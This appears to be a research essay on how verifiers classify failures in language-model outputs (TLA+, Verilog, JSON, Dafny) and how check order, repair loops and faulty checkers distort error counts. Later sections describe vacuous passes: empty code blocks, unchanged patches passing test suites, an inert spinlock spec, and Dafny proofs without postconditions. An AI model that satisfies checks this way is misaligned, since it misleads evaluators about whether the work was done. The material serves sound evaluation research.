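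The syntactic errors in the benchmark often came from other notations. DeepSeek-R1 tended to write mathematical symbols such as ∩ and ∀ instead of the plain keyboard characters that TLA+ tools require, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mixed in syntax from languages such as Python. The same models had written a short TLA+ file without such errors, so they could follow the grammar but failed to keep to it over a longer and more complicated file.

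The translation setup moved two of the three syntax failures to the runtime phase, which shows that the stage at which outputs fail also depends on how they are generated. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* illustrates this with tools that fix reported software bugs.

 

The 2025 study found that 51.3% of the tasks failed by Agentless, which follows a fixed pipeline, involved looking for the bug in the wrong place. Unlike Agentless, the agent OpenHands can test and revise its work, and 49.1% of its failed tasks involved errors at that stage. These errors became more common on harder problems. The tasks have few hard structural constraints, so the comparison with TLA+ is loose.

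By May 2026, newer models had largely stopped making syntactic errors in TLA+. *Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, a SIGOPS article by the benchmark's developers, gives scores for eleven models. Most were close to 100% on syntax, and their runtime scores ranged from 30% to 92%. Even the latest leading models averaged only about 46% on conformance and 41% on invariants. These averages include partial credit, so they don't give the fraction of attempts that failed.

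Harder systems now lower scores for running, conformance and invariants, but barely affect syntax. On simple locks, nearly every model scored highly in all four phases. On Etcd Raft and three other complex distributed systems, syntax scores stayed at or near 100%, but some system models would not run, and those that did scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants. The new version of the benchmark compares individual steps of the real system with the system model, so its conformance scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025, but the change in syntax scores is clear.

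A typical conformance failure looks reasonable to a reader. When a server in ZooKeeper changes its vote, the real code replaces the old vote with the new one. Claude Sonnet's system model kept both votes, as many textbook models do, so it could reach vote counts that the real system never produces. These limits apply to language models without specialised tools. Specula, an agent the same team is developing for TLA+, achieves full conformance and invariant scores on the benchmark's current tasks.

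Syntactic errors have also become rarer in other formal languages. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that syntactic errors, including type errors, fell from 27% of attempts with GPT-4 to 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. These figures compare generations of models, so they don't show how errors change with task difficulty.

Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, tested four Claude models on a notation that was already familiar to them, JavaScript. The models described three systems from the same benchmark, writing each specification as a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. Each model wrote five specifications per system, without correction, so the results are rates per attempt.

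All 40 specifications for the spinlock and a distributed lock service passed every phase, but none of the 20 for Etcd Raft did. The spinlock has three observable states and the lock service has 20, while the checker found roughly 130,000 for Raft within eight steps.

| Model | Loaded and ran cleanly | Recorded steps reproduced, out of 97 | Reproduced all 97 | Kept every invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
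| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 5 | 49–93 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 83–95 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 of 5 | 83–93 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 of 5 | 95–97 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

None of the 20 failed at syntax or runtime. Sixteen first failed at conformance, mostly because of the rule for granting votes. In one case, a server that had voted for itself in term 2 received a request from an eligible candidate in term 3. The specification correctly moved the server to term 3 but wrongly had it refuse the vote.

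The other four, all by Fable 5, reproduced every recorded step and then broke the invariant that a server must never mark more log entries as committed than its log contains. Fable's code copied the number of committed entries from the leader's message without limiting it to the length of the server's log. Fable wrote in a comment that a Raft leader never sends a number that is too high. That is true of Raft, but the checker also tried messages that a correct leader would not send.

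The specifications were better than their score of 0 out of 20 suggests. Every specification by Sonnet, Opus and Fable reproduced at least 86% of the 97 recorded steps, but a pass required all of them. A specification that Dubray wrote by hand did pass.

The models also did worse when they had to fit the spinlock into a more elaborate JavaScript pattern. They reproduced between 28.6% and 81.4% of its recorded steps on average, compared with 100% for the plain function. Every file still parsed in an initial test of that pattern, so the extra structure in a familiar language led to wrong behaviour rather than syntax errors.

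The study has a single author, who also invented the elaborate pattern, and all the models come from one company. The recorded runs include no crashes and little network disruption, so they test only part of Raft's behavior.

### Deeper nesting

In both system-modelling studies, the hard task differs from the easy one in many ways. Two studies from April 2026 instead graded task difficulty by how deeply the output is nested.

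In *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models turn English descriptions into hardware assertions, which are short formal statements about how a circuit's signals must behave over time. An assertion might state, for example, that a grant follows every request within three clock cycles. The syntax trees get deeper from tier D1 to tier D4. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for the task and compared it with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4 and the original Llama.

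They report two numbers. The syntax pass rate is the fraction of all outputs that compile, so it is a rate per attempt. The equivalence rate covers only the outputs that compiled, and is the fraction for which a formal tool proved that the generated assertion and the reference imply each other. Subtracting it from 100% gives a conditional failure rate. For the fine-tuned model, averaged over five runs, the numbers work out as follows:

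| Result | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile (of all outputs) | 0.4% | 1.5% | 16.2% | 25.8% |
| Wrong meaning (of those that compiled) | 3.1% | 10.8% | 20.9% | 37.9% |
| Correct (of all outputs) | 96.5% | 87.9% | 66.3% | 46.1% |

Both kinds of failure become more common with depth. The general-purpose models also compiled less often as depth increased. At D3 and D4 they still compiled more often than the fine-tuned model, but their assertions more often had the wrong meaning. The equivalence rate of the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from about 65% at D2 to about 45% at D4, and the original Llama's fell from 23.5% to 7.8%.

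For every model, most outputs that failed to compile had structural errors, meaning the parser reported a missing or unexpected element. The rate of these errors rose with depth. Type errors, which this study counts as syntax errors, became more noticeable in the higher tiers but remained less common than structural errors.

An assertion with the wrong meaning can be stricter than the reference, looser than it, or unrelated to it, meaning that neither implies the other. Unrelated assertions became more common with depth. At D4, they made up between 29% and 32% of the general-purpose models' compiled outputs and about 20% of the fine-tuned model's. Fu and colleagues take this increase as a sign that models increasingly lose the intended meaning, because a single wrong operator can often leave an assertion merely too strict or too loose.

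The robot language that Li and colleagues invented is an extreme case of an unfamiliar format. These are rates for Mimo-V2-flash with nonsense keywords:

| Nesting depth | Parsed (of all outputs) | Exact structure (of all outputs) | Exact structure (of those that parsed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.0% | 39.0% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 21.5% | 9.0% | 41.9% |
| 20 | 10.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

At depth 2, the main difficulty was writing a program that parsed, and nearly all the programs that parsed had the right structure. At depth 20, nine out of ten programs did not parse, and almost all the rest had the wrong structure.

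At depth 10, 65.0% of GPT-5-mini's programs parsed and 60.5% left the robot in the right final state, but only 6.0% had exactly the required structure. Judged by final state, the model's failures were mostly syntactic, since 35% of its programs did not parse and only 4.5% parsed but left the robot in the wrong state.

Li and colleagues also gave the models an easier task with the same kind of grammar and keywords. A model could write any program that took the robot to a given final state, instead of having to follow nested instructions. GPT-5.2's programs parsed 95.5% of the time on this task, compared with 38.0% when it had to reproduce the nesting. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 100% and 68.5%. A short, flat program can often reach the goal, so these models could usually follow an unfamiliar grammar until the output had to be deeply nested.

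### Familiar and rare formats

We can compare the studies that give rates by the fraction of failures that occurred at the first check. For the robot language, we count any program without the exact structure as a failure.

| Format and models | Easiest tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Invented robot language, Mimo-V2-flash | 95% | 90% |
| Hardware assertions, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 48% |
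| JavaScript specifications, four Claude models | No failures | 0% |

These results suggest that as tasks get harder, errors in familiar formats tend to shift from syntax to problems with the output as a whole. The clearest example is JavaScript, where all 20 failed Raft specifications still parsed. The contest programs are weaker evidence of the same shift. In rare formats, syntax seems to fail more often as outputs grow. Syntax errors became more common with depth in both the robot language and the hardware assertions, which have few public examples.

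In rare formats, failures of meaning or structure also increase, and they can increase faster than syntax errors. That is why syntax errors fell slightly as a share of all errors for the robot language, even though the fraction of programs that did not parse rose from 58% to 90%.

Whether a format counts as rare depends on the language model as well as the format. In 2025, three of four language models could not write a parseable TLA+ specification of Etcd Raft in the basic setup, while 2026 models almost always could. SIGOPS attributes the high syntax scores largely to the many TLA+ examples in training data.

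But familiarity can't be the only factor. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama on roughly 72,000 examples of hardware assertions, yet at D3 and D4 it made syntax errors more often than general-purpose models without that training. It may have been too small, or its training data may have contained few deeply nested assertions. A direct test would vary familiarity and difficulty together over a wide range with the same models, which none of these studies did.

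If the pattern holds, a model writing a longer school timetable in JSON should mainly make more double bookings. If it writes the same timetable in the file format of an obscure scheduling package, it should also leave out more brackets.

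## How much of the change comes from the order of the checks?

A change in the mix of errors can come partly from the order of the verifier's checks. If fewer outputs fail the first check, more of them reach the later checks, so failures on those checks can become more common even when the model is no worse at what they test.

Suppose 40% of the outputs from an old version of a model fail to parse, but only 5% from a new version do. In both versions, 10% of the outputs that parse break a domain rule, and 30% of the outputs that parse and obey the rules fail as a whole.

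| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic error | 40% | 5% |
| Semantic error | 6% | 9.5% |
| Global-consistency error | 16.2% | 25.7% |
| Pass | 37.8% | 59.9% |

The new version is as good at global consistency as the old one, even though global-consistency errors rise from 16.2% to 25.7% of outputs and from 26% to 64% of all failures. Many of the old version's other errors went uncounted because its outputs failed the syntax check first.

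Masking can also make a growing problem look smaller. In the invented robot language, structural failures became far more common among programs that parsed as nesting depth rose from 10 to 20. Yet the share of all programs that parsed but had the wrong structure fell from 12.5% to 9.5%, only because so few programs at depth 20 reached the structural check.

The JavaScript specifications of Etcd Raft don't have this problem, because none of them failed early enough to hide a later error.

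### Circuit models before and after training

The Verilog tests by Liu and colleagues, with ten attempts at each of 156 problems, give enough detail to measure the effect.

Gemini 3 Pro failed mainly at syntax, while GPT-5.4 made syntactic errors in only 1.2% of its outputs and functional errors in 16.6%. GPT-5.4 passed more often, at 81.7% compared with 64.4% for Gemini. All of GPT-5.2's outputs parsed, but 7.6% broke a static rule.

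The researchers also compared models before and after two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example solutions, here in Verilog. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever produced the better attempts. The researchers applied reinforcement learning to two versions of K2-Think, an open model whose earlier training had included no circuit code. An attempt earned 0.1 points for the right format and 1 point for passing the testbench.

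In the table, an output "compiled" if it had no syntactic or semantic error. The third column follows from the published rates.

| Models, before → after | Did not compile | Functional errors (of all outputs) | Functional errors (of those that compiled) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B → CodeV-R1-Distill-7B (fine-tuning) | 63.9% → 5.2% | 24.1% → 28.5% | 67% → 30% | 11.9% → 66.3% |
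| DS-R1-Distill-32B → ScaleRTL-32B (fine-tuning) | 35.7% → 3.0% | 15.3% → 22.0% | 24% → 23% | 49.0% → 75.0% |
| K2-Think-SFT (reinforcement learning) | 22.3% → 11.6% | 13.1% → 16.6% | 17% → 19% | 64.5% → 71.8% |
| K2-Think (reinforcement learning) | 18.8% → 10.3% | 14.0% → 16.7% | 17% → 19% | 67.1% → 73.1% |

In all four cases, compile errors fell and functional errors rose as a share of all outputs. Liu and colleagues suggest that the fall caused the rise through "selection pressure". In their account, outputs that once failed to compile now reach the testbench, where many fail because the model doesn't know enough about hardware. They conclude that training mainly teaches models to compile, and that pretraining sets the limit on how well they can design circuits.

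If a model learned only to write code that compiles, the fraction of its compiling outputs that fail the testbench should stay about the same. We can therefore estimate the effect of masking by applying the fraction from before training to the larger number of outputs that compile afterward.

For the 32-billion-parameter pair, this predicts functional errors in 23.1% of outputs. The actual figure was 22.0%, so masking can account for the entire rise. For K2-Think-SFT, the prediction is 14.9%, which accounts for about half of the rise from 13.1% to 16.6%. The rest is less than two percentage points, too small to draw conclusions from with 156 problems.

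The totals don't show that reinforcement learning made K2-Think-SFT worse on 34 problems while improving it on 46. On 13 of the 34, the model had mostly passed before training, but afterwards it mostly made functional errors and never passed in ten attempts. Masking can't explain these losses, since the earlier attempts had already reached the testbench and passed. For K2-Think, all 107 problems that it mostly passed before training stayed in that category.

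### Why the 7B result doesn't fit

The smallest model, at 7B, is the exception. If its rate of functional errors among outputs that compiled had stayed the same after fine-tuning, 63.5% of all its outputs would have had functional errors and 31.3% would have passed, but 66.3% passed. The model appears to have learned a good deal about circuits as well as how to write code that compiles.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the outputs that reached the testbench came from different problems before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, a syntactic error was the most common result on 97 of the 156 problems, so most of the outputs that compiled came from the other 59. If those 59 were unusually hard, the 67% failure rate makes the model look worse at designing circuits than it was.

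Tracking the same problems through training helps answer this. On 28 problems, the original model never passed and its most common result was a functional error. After fine-tuning, 11 of the 28 were still in that category, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence of a hard limit on what fine-tuning can teach. The fine-tuned model probably solved most of the other 17 at least once, since its code nearly always compiled. Learning to compile doesn't explain this well, because the original model's code for these problems already reached the testbench.

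The flat rates for the other models are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the newly compiling outputs came from harder problems, these models could have improved even though their failure rates stayed constant.

Medical researchers have a similar difficulty, which they call truncation by death. If a drug keeps very sick patients alive, average health among the survivors may fall even though the drug has harmed nobody. Zehavi and Nevo (2021) explain in *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* that comparing the survivors of two treatments therefore doesn't measure a causal effect. One solution is to compare only "always-survivors", the patients who would live under either treatment. But *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) points out that identifying these patients requires strong assumptions, because each patient's survival is known under only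 one treatment.

Language models are easier to test in this respect because researchers can give the same problem to both versions of a model many times, then compare functional errors only on problems where both versions usually compile. Liu and colleagues already have the outputs to do this.

### What first-failure labels can't tell us

Even with perfect checks, first-failure labels leave a wide range of possible rates of functional errors. The labels show functional errors in 6.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's outputs, but another 29.4% never reached the testbench. The true rate could be anywhere from 6.2%, if all of those untested outputs would have worked once someone corrected their compile errors, to 35.6%, if none would have.

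For GPT-5.4, the range is only 16.6% to 18.4%. We therefore can't tell from the labels which model designs faulty circuits more often. If more than about 40% of Gemini's hidden outputs also had functional errors, Gemini would be worse.

This is a version of the competing-risks problem in statistics. An animal dies only once, so a study can record when it died and of what, but not when something else would have killed it. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, distinguishes "crude" survival probabilities, which describe deaths from one cause while the others are also present, from "net" probabilities, which would apply if that cause were the only one. First-failure rates are like crude probabilities, while the rate of functional errors we would see if every output compiled is like a net probability.

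It would be convenient to assume that the causes are independent, but Tsiatis proved that crude data can't test this assumption. Whatever the crude probabilities are, a set of independent causes exists that would produce exactly the same ones. The assumption can also lead to large errors. In an example with two causes, let the probability of escaping the first until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ be

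exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

If only the first cause existed, the chance of surviving to age 10 would be exp(−1), or 37%. Someone with perfect crude data who wrongly assumed independence would calculate exp(−2), or 14%.

The range for Gemini has the same form as a standard result for machines that can fail in two ways, which Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, credit to Peterson. The lower bound counts only the observed failures from one cause, and the upper bound adds all the failures from the other. They also warn that assuming the causes are independent can make a machine look much more reliable than it is. For example, a good engineer services a part when it seems likely to break, so the failures that maintenance prevents are not a random sample.

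The analogy is imperfect because any cause of death can come first, while a verifier always checks syntax first. Masking therefore never hides a syntactic error, so we know Gemini's syntactic error rate in this test exactly. Only the error rates for later checks are uncertain.

### Were the hidden outputs any good?

Some evidence suggests that circuits that don't compile also tend to be worse designs. *VHDLSuite* (2026) tested models on VHDL, another language for describing circuits, and measured how closely the structure of their code matched a reference solution. On one set of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's designs averaged 79% similarity when they succeeded, 58% when they compiled but failed when run, and 29% when they didn't compile. The other models showed the same order. But the measure compares syntax trees, and a compile error can break the tree of an otherwise good design, so the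 gap probably overstates the difference in design quality.

Other evidence suggests that many of Gemini's syntactic errors had little to do with circuit design. *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (Fu, Karri and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 202 Verilog tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro came first. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 100 for hardware quality, with 0 for any design that failed to parse, synthesize or pass simulation. Gemini's weighted average, which counted complex tasks more heavily, was 78.5. Since no attempt can score more than 100, at least 78.5% of its attempts, by weight, must have passed every check. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it passed 64.4% of the time.

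The two studies used different tasks, weights and sampling settings, so their figures aren't strictly comparable. But most of the tasks in both came from VerilogEval, and the study with the higher pass rate added 47 tasks that often require several interdependent modules. The prompt, or the method for extracting code from the answers, seems likely to have caused some of Gemini's syntax errors.

The text around the code can have a large effect on whether an answer counts as valid. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026), which included models as small as TinyLlama-1.1B, using a more restrictive prompt and automatically cleaning up the answers raised the share of valid Verilog from 0% to 60% without changing the models. When code fails only because of the text around it, the failure is weak evidence about whether the circuit would work.

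Gemini 3.1 Pro made syntactic errors in 8.4% of its outputs, 21 percentage points fewer than Gemini 3 Pro, and its functional errors also fell, from 6.2% to 4.8%. If most of the outputs hidden by the older model's syntactic errors had been bad designs, we might have expected functional errors to rise. This is weak evidence, however, because the newer version could simply be better at circuits.

### When syntax uses up the repair budget

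Repair loops, which return a checker's error message to the model and ask for a corrected output, can cause masking of their own. Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, had five language models write programs in MiniZinc, a language for describing problems such as timetables so that a solver can search for an answer. Each program went through four checks:

1. It had to compile.
2. The solver had to find a solution within 30 seconds.
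3. The solution had to be in the right format.
4. A majority of test programs, also written by a language model, had to accept the solution.

A program that failed one of the first three checks went back to the model for repair, up to four times. After each repair, the checks restarted from the first one, in case the change had introduced a new syntax error.

Across the models, syntactic errors were the most common and format errors the least common. Claude Sonnet 4 made the fewest errors overall. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the most syntactic errors but few failures at the solver or the final check. Song and Cohen think its programs probably used up their repair attempts on syntax and never reached the later checks, so the low count of later errors doesn't show that the model was good at describing the problems.

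To see how strong this effect can be, suppose every version of a program, original or repaired, has an 80% chance of failing to compile. The chance that the original and all four repairs fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. About a third of the programs would then add five syntactic errors each to the total and no errors of any other kind. In practice the share could be higher, because models often repeat a mistake when they try to repair it.

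The counts would overrepresent syntactic errors even with unlimited repairs, because every version of a program goes through the compiler and only the versions that compile reach the later checks. Dividing the errors at each check by the number of times that check ran would remove this bias, but it wouldn't show how the versions that failed to compile would have done on those later checks.

### How to look behind the first failure

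The most direct remedy is to repair the syntax and test the output again, which doesn't take much work. In the Verilog tests, Gemini 3 Pro had about 460 outputs whose syntax errors hid any functional errors. Repairing and retesting a random sample of 100 would give an estimate of their functional error rate to within about 10 percentage points. The range of possible functional error rates across all outputs would then shrink from 29 points to about 6.

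However, the repair must not change the design itself. If a language model adds a missing "end" and also corrects a counter that resets one step too late, the second test will miss that functional error. Using the smallest edit that makes the code compile reduces this risk. Some outputs will be so broken that several repairs are equally plausible, so there is no definite answer to whether the original design worked. Researchers should count these outputs separately.

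In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) developed a tool that turns an unfinished Rust program into a complete one while the model is still writing it. The tool closes open brackets and fills gaps with placeholders of whatever type the code needs. The ordinary Rust compiler can then find type errors in the part the model has written. For a small language based on Rust, they proved that the tool never causes the compiler to reject a program that the model could still complete correctly. The placeholders crash when run, so the method can reveal hidden semantic errors but not functional ones.

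Constrained decoding can also expose later errors by preventing some syntactic errors, provided that it doesn't also change the design. In a parallel from competing-risks research, Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, proved that under certain conditions, data on individual differences can overcome the limit that Tsiatis found. According to reading notes on the paper, one way to meet a central condition is to have a characteristic that affects the risks to different degrees.

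Scoring parts separately also helps. If a school timetable of 40 lessons has one missing bracket, a program can still read most of the lessons one by one and find any scheduled for hour 27. It can also find some global-consistency errors, such as two lessons that put Okafor in different rooms at nine on Monday, because these clash whatever the unreadable part contains. But it can't check whether class 7A has too few mathematics lessons, since the missing ones may be in the unreadable part. The partial syntax scores in the TLA+ benchmark work similarly.

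The easiest remedy is to report conditional failure rates, which need no new tests. They correspond to cause-specific hazards in statistics, the rates at which individuals who are still alive die from particular causes. *Missing covariates in competing risks analysis* describes these as the basic quantities that can be estimated from competing-risks data. A conditional rate should come with the number of outputs it is based on and the problems they came from. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the 67% failure rate at the testbench is based on only 36% of its outputs, most of them from 59 of the 156 problems.

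## Can the checks themselves be wrong?

Conditional failure rates are only as accurate as the checks used to measure them. A check can reject a correct output (a false failure) or accept a faulty one (a false pass). A false failure at an early check discards a good output and inflates the count of early errors. After a false pass, the error is either counted in a later category or missed entirely.

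If the checks make more mistakes on harder tasks, the mix of model errors will seem to change. Suppose that, on easy and hard tasks alike, 10% of a model's timetables don't parse and 30% of the rest contain a double booking. The program that extracts the JSON from the model's answers wrongly rejects 2% of the parseable files on easy tasks, but 20% on hard tasks, where the answers are longer. Syntactic errors then appear to rise from 11.8% to 28% of all timetables, and global-consistency errors appear to fall from 26.5% to 21.6%, although the model's true error rates haven't changed.

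### Correct answers marked wrong

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with one to twelve instructions, such as writing an essay in exactly three paragraphs without the letter "e". The chance that a model followed all the instructions fell steeply as their number grew. Ordinary programs, not language models, checked each of the 36 kinds of instruction.

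One instruction asks for the solution to a logic puzzle in JSON. To find it, the checker took everything from the first opening brace in the answer to the last closing brace. This works if the answer contains one JSON object, but not if it contains two, as in this made-up example:

```
{"objects": ["lamp", "desk"], "relations": ["lamp above desk"]}
{"Bob": "cat", "Carol": "fish"}
```

Each line is valid JSON, but the two together are not a single valid object. The parser therefore rejected the answer even when the puzzle solution on the second line was right. This caused 1,051 false failures, or 19.2% of all failures on the puzzles. Correcting the fault would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's puzzle score from 15% to 59%.

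The checker was counting correct answers as syntactic errors. Another of the 36 instructions asks for JSON, and a model given both may answer with two objects. The fault probably became more common as prompts got longer, which would make the models look worse at JSON on harder tasks.

To find such faults, Vasileva had Claude Opus 4.6 re-examine samples of answers that had narrowly failed, then checked the disputed cases by hand. The audit found four main faults:

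| Fault in the checker | Extent | Corrected before the final analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Graded the first passage marked as the answer instead of the last | At least 7,581 results | Yes |
| Counted JSON, tables and bullet lists as sentences | 33–59% of near misses on sentence-order rules | Yes |
| Read several JSON objects as one | 1,051 false failures | Yes |
| Could not read some list formats in an ordering task | About 27% of sampled failures | No |

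The corrected JSON parser takes the first complete object with the expected fields. If a model writes a wrong draft before its final solution, the parser could still grade the draft.

An earlier audit of a version with 30 kinds of instruction found problems with 5,733 of 55,962 reported failures, or 10.2%. Nearly two-thirds of these problems came from models' comments on their own work. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j" and then break the rule by adding a note that it had avoided "j". Such notes accounted for 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on banned letters, so the model was often penalized when the text before the note had followed the instruction.

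Some faults in the checks appeared only when a prompt combined instructions. If a prompt banned digits and also asked for a numbered list, models wrote "one." and "two.", which the list parser couldn't recognize. The reference answers could be wrong too. In 106 of 189 logic puzzles, the clues allowed more than one solution, but the checker accepted only one.

### Passing by doing too little

A vacuous pass occurs when an output passes a check only because it does or claims too little to fail it. One of Vasileva's instructions requires a certain number of code blocks. Of the answers that passed, 82.4% contained empty blocks, with only the opening and closing marks. The figure ranged from 50.7% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 100% for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The paper describes the check as requiring non-empty blocks, so the program apparently didn't enforce that requirement.

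The study also included 444 prompts with contradictory instructions, such as avoiding the letter "e" while using the word "telephone". No model passed all the checks on any of them. Vasileva's conclusion from this that the checkers are "airtight" is too strong. The test would expose a checker that wrongly accepted one half of a contradiction when the model had satisfied the other half, but it can't detect a checker that accepts empty code blocks.

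Software projects' test suites can also pass incorrect code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared model-written changes to open-source projects with the human-written originals. It ran the projects' test suites and then inspected all 212 changes by hand. One category of incorrect code was the empty patch, in which the model left the code unchanged. An empty patch introduces no syntax errors and passes any test suite that the old code passed.

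### Four spinlocks that passed every internal check

Dubray's experiments with JavaScript specifications show how much a set of checks can miss. Four Claude models each wrote one specification of the spinlock in the Asterinas operating system. They used the more elaborate of the two JavaScript patterns, in which an action proposes a change and a separate part of the specification accepts or rejects it.

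Each specification had to load correctly. A program then explored the states the specification could reach in up to six steps, and three invariants had to hold in all of them. For example, two threads (parts of a program that run side by side) must never hold the lock at once.

All of these checks test only the specification. To compare it with the real lock, Dubray added code to the Asterinas kernel that logged every lock operation, then ran a test in which two threads competed for the lock. The test ran on a single simulated processor, where a thread waiting for a lock held by the other would have waited forever, so the competing thread used a version of the operation that gives up if the lock is taken.

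The log yielded 28 steps, each with the state before, the action and the state after. The state was which thread, if any, held the lock. To replay a step, the checker put the specification into the first state, performed the action and compared the result with the second state.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, exploration and invariants | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
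| Distinct states reached | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Attempts to take the lock, out of 17 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Releases, out of 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All recorded steps | 89.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 21.4% |
| Steps that changed the state, out of 22 | 19 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Haiku's specification passed vacuously. Its actions dropped their inputs, so it rejected every proposal and never left its initial state, which meant it could not crash or let two threads hold the lock at once. The exploration tool still reported 326,592 "states explored" for all four specifications, because it counts steps rather than distinct states. With six possible inputs at each step and a depth of six, that count is always 7 × 6⁶.

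Haiku scored 21.4%, the same as a specification that does nothing would score. In six of the 28 recorded steps (21.4%), a thread tried to take a lock that the other thread held, so the state stayed the same. Haiku reproduced those six steps and none of the 22 in which the state changed.

Fable's failure is harder to interpret. Its specification kept a private record of each thread's status, and its release action worked only if that record showed the thread holding the lock. During exploration, a thread always took the lock before releasing it, so the record was correct and the release worked. In the replay, the checker set only what was observable, which was whether the lock was held and by whom. The private record didn't match, so the release did nothing and the lock stayed held in all 11 cases.

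Dubray calls this a modelling defect and elsewhere describes the result as a spinlock that never releases, but the paper also reports that the lock does release when the specification runs from its initial state. The failure is still real, because the task required specifications to support replay from any observed state and Fable's did not. But it is more like a fault in the connection to the checker than a misunderstanding of locks. Someone who looked only at the score of 0 out of 11 would probably conclude that Fable had misunderstood locks.

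Opus, Fable and Sonnet all failed the same three other steps. In each, a thread tried to take a free lock using an operation that gives up if the lock is busy. The real lock lets the thread take it.

The invariants could not have caught even a lock that truly never releases. Dubray tested this by making a correct specification's release action do nothing. The specification still satisfied all three invariants, because they only forbid bad states, such as two threads holding the lock at once, and that never happens if the first thread keeps it forever. A useful extra check is whether the lock can become free again from every state in which a thread holds it. The altered specification fails this check, and Haiku's would fail a similar one for taking the lock. Neither check would catch Fable's error, because Fable's lock works when the exploration begins at the initial state.

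### Faults in the replay

Replaying recorded steps is a stricter test, but it can also be wrong. Dubray's second system, a lock service for several computers, keeps a set of clients that are waiting for the lock. In the first version of the recorded steps, clients joined this set in the order they sent their requests, but the network sometimes delivers requests in a different order. As a result, ten real grants and releases appeared as steps in which nothing happened. Dubray found the error while calculating how well a specification that does nothing would score, then corrected the steps and repeated the study.

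The six unchanging spinlock steps, which gave Haiku's inert specification a score of 21.4%, also led to false failures in TLA+. When the prompt didn't spell out how the lock behaves, the system models by Opus and Sonnet scored 78.6% (22 out of 28). They treated taking a busy lock as an action that can't occur, which is normal in TLA+, but the replay counted the missing next state as a failure. They were right on every step the checker could replay.

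Faults like these can also put an error in the wrong category. The benchmark adds its invariants to each TLA+ file under fixed names. One of Sonnet's files already defined MutualExclusion, so the combined file defined it twice and no longer parsed. The benchmark recorded this as a broken invariant, although the specification satisfied all seven invariants once Dubray resolved the clash.

A flexible checker can have the opposite problem and be too lenient. The benchmark normally uses an AI agent to match TLA+ models to the recorded behaviour. In Haiku's TLA+ model, the action for acquiring the lock only starts a request for it. The agent adopted that definition, chose recorded events to fit it and gave the model 19 out of 19. The score shows that the model agrees with the records under its own definition of the action, but not that it meets the definition everyone else used.

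### Proofs that prove very little

Formal proof can have these problems too. The programming language Dafny has a built-in verifier, which tries to prove that a program satisfies its postconditions, the statements about its results that follow the word "ensures". If the program has no postconditions, the verifier has little to prove.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, divide verification into three "surfaces", each of which they measure only on outputs that passed the one before:

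1. Does the verifier accept the program?
2. Does a postcondition refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification say what the user wanted?

For the second question, they use a simple test that takes less than 10 milliseconds. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the postconditions of a method, Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the predicates and functions defined in the separate specification S. The method passes if n ≥ 1 and

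p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ) for at least one i and one p ∈ Preds(S).

They applied this test to an existing method that writes programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python, using Claude Opus 4.7 as the model.

| Benchmark | Verifier accepted (of all attempts) | Had any postcondition (of those accepted) | Referred to the specification (of those accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
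| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

The model may have been following the worked example in its prompt rather than taking a shortcut, since the example had no postcondition either. The example instead listed expected results for particular inputs, which Dafny assumes are correct during verification and checks only when the program runs. The verifier did prove other things, such as that the program terminates, but usually nothing about whether the program's answers were right.

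On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts still passed the basic tests. Programs with a postcondition passed less often than those without one (80.2% compared with 94.2%), perhaps because the model wrote postconditions for harder problems. A vacuous proof is therefore not a sign of a bad program, but it provides almost no evidence about the program's answers.

The researchers acknowledge that their test makes errors in both directions. It rejects a meaningful postcondition such as "the result is twice x" if the formula appears directly in the method instead of in the specification. It also accepts a postcondition that refers to a useless predicate. In one of their examples, a method should return the largest number in a list, but the predicate MaxCorrect requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes both the verifier and the test.

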